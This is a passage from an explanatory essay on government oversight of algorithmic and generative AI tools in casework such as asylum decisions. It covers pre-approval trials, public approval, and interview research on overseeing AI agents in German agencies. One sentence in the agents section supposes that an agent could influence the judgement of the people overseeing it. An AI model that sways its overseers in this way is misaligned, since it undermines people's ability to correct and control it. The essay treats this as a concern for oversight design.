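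Green also wants experiments to test whether people can oversee the algorithm in practice. These would start with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then move to the officials who would use the tool. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how staff use it after launch. For contracts, Abbasi and colleagues suggest having representative users try the system in realistic scenarios before the agency accepts delivery.

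The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local governments is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the US procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final version responds to them.

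Generative tools don't fit this approval process well, because it assumes that an agency adopts one system for one purpose at an identifiable time. A general assistant such as Copilot can come with the office software, and staff may start using it for casework without anyone deciding that they should. An approved tool may also behave differently after its model is updated or its standing instructions change. An approval would have to specify the task, the model and the instructions, and state which changes require new tests.

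Delay is an obvious objection. Vendors may retire a model within 18 months, and a slow approval could use up much of that time. People in a backlog would also wait longer for any real benefit. Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses, so fewer uses would be delayed. An agency could also seek public approval once for the purpose the model serves, then repeat only the tests when the model changes.

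The cost would fall hardest on small public bodies. A town council can't run trials with hundreds of caseworkers. Agencies could share results, but Green cites research showing that how officials respond to algorithms depends on local details, so results from one office might not hold in another.

People also make mistakes in casework without AI, and those mistakes continue while a government waits for proof of a tool's value. Before the Home Office's summary tool went live, the department was already far below its own target for decision quality. Green's test partly addresses this problem because its standard is whether the algorithm improves human decisions, so a tool with some errors could pass. But the burden of proof still falls on the tool, and nobody had to justify the existing process in the same way. A fair trial would measure errors in unaided casework as carefully as errors in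 casework done with the tool.

Finally, someone has to handle the cases that no trial anticipated. Tests and audits measure what usually happens, so even a good result is little evidence of what will happen to a claimant whose circumstances are rare. Green objects to treating human oversight as sufficient, but he agrees that removing it would be wrong. An agency could accept his whole proposal and still need a caseworker who can open the transcript and depart from the summary.

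### AI agents and continuous oversight

Approval before use is harder to rely on when the software acts by itself. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and uses other software along the way. In asylum work, an agent might request a missing document, search the country notes, update the file and draft the letter. If it took 12 such steps per case, 1,000 cases would produce 12,000 actions. Approving each one in 30 seconds, which is rarely enough time to check anything, would take a person 100 hours.

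Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies about how their organisations oversee digital projects. Specialist units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable power, including vetoes. But they got involved only when something triggered a review, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a move from proof of concept to internal prototype, and they generally did not monitor systems after approving them. Some officials reduced the scope of projects in advance to avoid conflict with these units.

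Schmitz and colleagues argue that this arrangement can't keep up with agents, because they produce too many events for a separate unit to consider. They want to move much of the oversight to the departments whose work the agents do, with some central control. The same interviews show why that would be difficult. Officials described staff outside the digital units as short of technical skills and time, and said they saw the oversight of imperfect tools as a burden. An agent could also influence the judgement of the people overseeing it.

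Six interviews in one country are a small basis for general claims, especially since the officials all came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. They also mostly described existing projects, not agents already in use. Still, their accounts show a weakness in any scheme that focuses on approval, including the public approval that Green proposes. His plan for monitoring after launch would matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, and it would need staff with time to do it.

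Some interviewees reported better results from teams that brought technical, legal and operational staff together throughout a project. Schmitz and colleagues also recommend designing the controls with the officials who will use them, in the language of their work. For example, a caseworker can do little with a list of software calls and token counts, but if the screen shows that the agent searched for guidance on "a single detention", she has a chance to notice that the search was wrong before the agent drafts the letter.
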